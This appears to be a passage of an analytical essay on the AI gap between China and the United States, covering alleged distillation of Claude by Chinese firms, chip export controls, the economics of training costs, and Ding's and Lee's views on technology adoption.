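In February 2026, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting answers from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, reported a further accusation in June, against Alibaba. Anthropic published larger numbers in September. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives those for Alibaba and DeepSeek, and The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* gives Moonshot's:

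| Company | Period | Exchanges alleged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before late February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Before late February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Before late February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to what a company gained. Epoch AI assumes about 10,000 tokens per exchange, which would give MiniMax about 130 billion tokens and DeepSeek, in the earlier period, 1.5 billion. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to pass R1's reasoning to smaller models, so MiniMax's total would be very useful and DeepSeek's fairly minor. But 10,000 may be much too high. In September three American security agencies put the total for six Chinese companies at "billions of tokens across millions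 of exchanges", which suggests closer to a thousand tokens per exchange.

The agencies' joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), also claims that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy and makes development much faster and cheaper. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless the next day. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, quote its spokesperson calling distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies use too. Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate in general, but objects to rivals using its models in breach of its terms and its ban on access from China.

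Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains in its Kimi K3 came from changes to the model's design. American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu that month. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then threatened sanctions.

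Distillation is widespread in China. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents for the Straits Times article and found that the practice had moved from universities into ordinary industrial use. In one 2024 project, researchers in Shanghai used about 5,000 answers from o1 to help train an Alibaba model. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

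Sources disagree about how much of China's progress it explains. An American official told Reuters it was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several. The agencies date the campaigns to late 2024 or earlier, and China's lag shrank around then. But reasoning models arrived at the same time, and China already had much of what it needed to build them.

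The best evidence that distillation mattered is that Chinese companies reportedly slowed down when it became harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reported in late November that Zhipu's next flagship model was behind schedule, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. Moonshot had also slowed down and had begun collecting answers from Google's and Meta's models instead. These accounts come from unnamed sources and leave unclear how much of the delay had other causes, but they suggest that distillation was saving these companies time.

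### Compute and export controls

Epoch AI concludes that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

The gain from DeepSeek's V3 to R1, 6.6 index points for the equivalent of about five times the compute, gives a rough idea of what a tenfold gap is worth. On the same logarithmic scale, ten times the compute is worth

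6.6 × log 10 / log 5 ≈ 9.4 points

That is about seven months of progress at 15.5 points a year, or five to eight and a half months with other plausible values for the effect of compute. Epoch also puts China's average lag at seven months. The match is partly luck, because the tenfold figure describes a few companies in one year. Still, it suggests that Chinese methods, including any gains from distillation, are about as efficient as American ones, and that a shortage of compute could account for most of the lag.

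The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies responded partly by renting chips in other countries' data centres. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

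A new American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Foreign data centres now need a licence to use controlled chips to supply "significant" compute to companies with Chinese headquarters or owners, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times puts the threshold at roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sellers also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies. Data centres that serve Chinese customers must identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

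If China lost a quarter of its compute, a tenfold gap would become about thirteenfold. By the calculation above, that would add only about one month to the lag. The effect could be much larger for a company that trains mainly on rented foreign chips. Moonshot reportedly expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips. Its newest model would be at least six months old on average instead of three, which would add at least three months to its lag.

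Export controls therefore seem to lengthen a lead by months rather than stop copying. They also don't block all access to chips. A former OpenAI researcher claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group all trained their latest models on Nvidia chips that the United States bars from China. Epoch AI thinks the gap in ability is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but it is less sure about the longer run, when China may make enough good chips of its own.

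Anthropic defends the export controls by arguing that they looked ineffective because Chinese companies progressed rapidly, when much of that progress came from distilling American models. It adds that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips. The second point is sound, but the first depends on how much distillation contributed, and Anthropic competes with the companies it is accusing.

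### Why cheaper training doesn't close the gap

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year, which helps leaders as well as followers. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of ability, and the performance effect gives everyone, including the richest developer, a better model for the same money. In their example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

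Suppose three developers each spend a fixed amount per training run, and the effective compute a dollar buys triples every year. The table shows how much effective compute each developer can buy, in millions of dollars at year 0 prices. A new ability, such as finding serious software flaws, requires $240 million of compute at those prices.

| Year | Leader, spending $100 million | Follower, spending $10 million | University, spending $1 million |
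|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | **300** | 30 | 3 |
| 3 | 2,700 | **270** | 27 |
| 5 | 24,300 | 2,430 | **243** |

The leader gets the ability in year 1, the follower in year 3 and the university in year 5. By the time the follower has it, the leader can train with ten times as much effective compute.

The leader's advantage over the follower in effective compute grows from 90 to 2,430 over the first three years, but the leader still has ten times as much. If ability rises with the logarithm of compute, the gap in ability stays the same. That gap widens if the leader also increases its spending, as the largest developers have done. A leader that doubled its budget every year would have 80 times the follower's effective compute by year 3.

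Followers catch up when there is little left to improve. For example, once programs could read handwritten digits almost perfectly, further spending could barely improve them. But in direct contests, a small lead can remain valuable. Pilz and colleagues give the example of financial trading, where a slightly faster program can take most of the profit.

The model initially assumes that everyone has the same methods and can use only models they trained themselves. In practice, secrecy can give the leader methods that followers lack, but open weights and distillation let followers benefit from models that others trained. That access may be why the lag between China and the United States has stayed at months, whereas a tenfold gap in spending produces a lag of about two years in the example.

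### Copying is not adoption

A country can copy a technology quickly and still get little from it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that how widely countries put new technologies to use decided which of them gained most from past industrial revolutions. His theory concerns general-purpose technologies, which improve many industries and keep getting better. Electricity is the usual example.

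Such technologies raise a country's productivity slowly because their users have to reorganise around them. At first, American factories drove all their machines from one central engine, through shafts and belts. To get the full benefit of electricity, they had to give each machine its own motor and rearrange the building. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the factories' mechanical power around 1900, and about half by 1920.

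Ding argues that the advantage goes to the country that spreads a new technology through the most industries, rather than, as in the standard account, to the country that invents it and dominates the new industry. He thinks this spread depends most on a large supply of ordinary engineers who can fit the technology to local needs, and on the schools and standards that produce them.

Ding supports this with three cases. In the first industrial revolution, France's science was at least as good as Britain's, but Britain had far more mechanics who could build, install and adapt iron machinery. In the second, Germany led in chemicals and in much of the science, but the United States became the most productive economy because it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts widely and trained mechanical engineers in large numbers. In the third case, American policymakers of the 1980s feared that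 Japan's strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors would make it the leading economic power (Wellisz, *Tomorrow's Electricity*, 2024). Ding argues that the United States kept its lead because computers spread more widely through its industry, helped by universities that trained many more software engineers.

Three cases can't rule out other explanations. The United States also had a huge home market and cheap raw materials, and Japan suffered a financial crash and an ageing population. Ding told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that he wasn't offering a complete explanation of Britain's rise. He was asking only how technology raised British productivity, if technology drove Britain's rise.

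His theory also explains little about uses of a technology that matter without spreading through the economy. The United States needed only a few atomic bombs for them to matter, and a single government agency could do a great deal with the best hacking model. But the argument is persuasive for economic growth. If AI takes ten to twenty years to reach everyday use, as Lee expected, a seven-month lead in building models is only 3 to 6 percent of that time.

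Ding and Lee agree that applying AI matters more than inventing it, but they disagree about whether China or the United States is better at applying it. Lee thought China had more of the ordinary engineers that most applications require. Ding counted 159 American universities that met a basic standard for AI research and 29 Chinese ones, though that count is better evidence about researchers than about ordinary engineers. Ding also found that in 2020 China ranked about 14th on measures of innovation but only about 47th on how well it spreads technology.

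### Has China led in implementation?

Lee put numbers on his forecast in *AI Superpowers*. He divided AI into four waves and split the two countries' combined capability in each, for 2018 and for five years later:

| Wave | Examples | China's share in 2018 | Lee's forecast for 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet AI | Recommendations, advertising | 50% | 60% |
| Business AI | Lending, diagnosis, fraud detection | 10% | 30% |
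| Perception AI | Face and speech recognition | 60% | 80% |
| Autonomous AI | Robots, driverless cars | 10% | 50% |

Lee's forecast was more modest than the slogan. He expected China to be clearly ahead in two waves of AI, level in one and still far behind in business software. He didn't list chatbots, which later became the best-known use of AI.

Estimates of how many people use generative AI, which includes chatbots, vary widely by source. In January 2026 Microsoft estimated that 28 percent of working-age Americans and about 16 percent of working-age Chinese had used it in the second half of 2025. That would be roughly 150 million people in China. China's official internet registry counted 602 million users in December 2025, or 43 percent of the whole population. Microsoft starts from data on the use of its own products, which may miss many Chinese people who use local apps on their phones.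 In an August 2025 survey, 55 percent of working-age Americans said they used generative AI, which is also well above Microsoft's figure.

China has more users on any of these counts, as Lee expected, simply because it has four times as many people. The United States appears to have a larger share of users in its population, which is closer to what Ding's theory requires. Neither government's figures show whether that lead is small or large.

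Driverless taxis fit Lee's forecast fairly well, though a little later than predicted. Baidu's service provided about 10 million driverless rides in 2025, while Waymo, the American leader, provided about 14 million. China's share of the two companies' total was therefore a little over 40 percent. China is far ahead in factories, where it installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with 34,000 in the United States. But many of these robots repeat fixed movements and use no machine learning, and China has much more manufacturing to automate.

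Lee's claim that China was ahead in making money from AI has held up badly for language models. MiniMax had revenue of about $53 million in the first nine months of 2025, while OpenAI reportedly took in about $4.3 billion in the first half. This comparison leaves out ByteDance and Alibaba, whose AI earns money through their shopping, video and advertising businesses, so it is weak evidence about the internet wave, where Lee expected China to do well.

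The Chinese government is now pushing adoption directly. In January 2026 eight of its agencies published a plan for AI in manufacturing that encourages small, cheap models, including distilled ones. Chinese developers have also attracted users abroad with cheap models. Epoch AI notes that several of the most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, are Chinese, but warns that most Claude customers don't access it through OpenRouter. Foreign use brings Chinese developers money and influence, but the productivity gains go to the countries where the users work.
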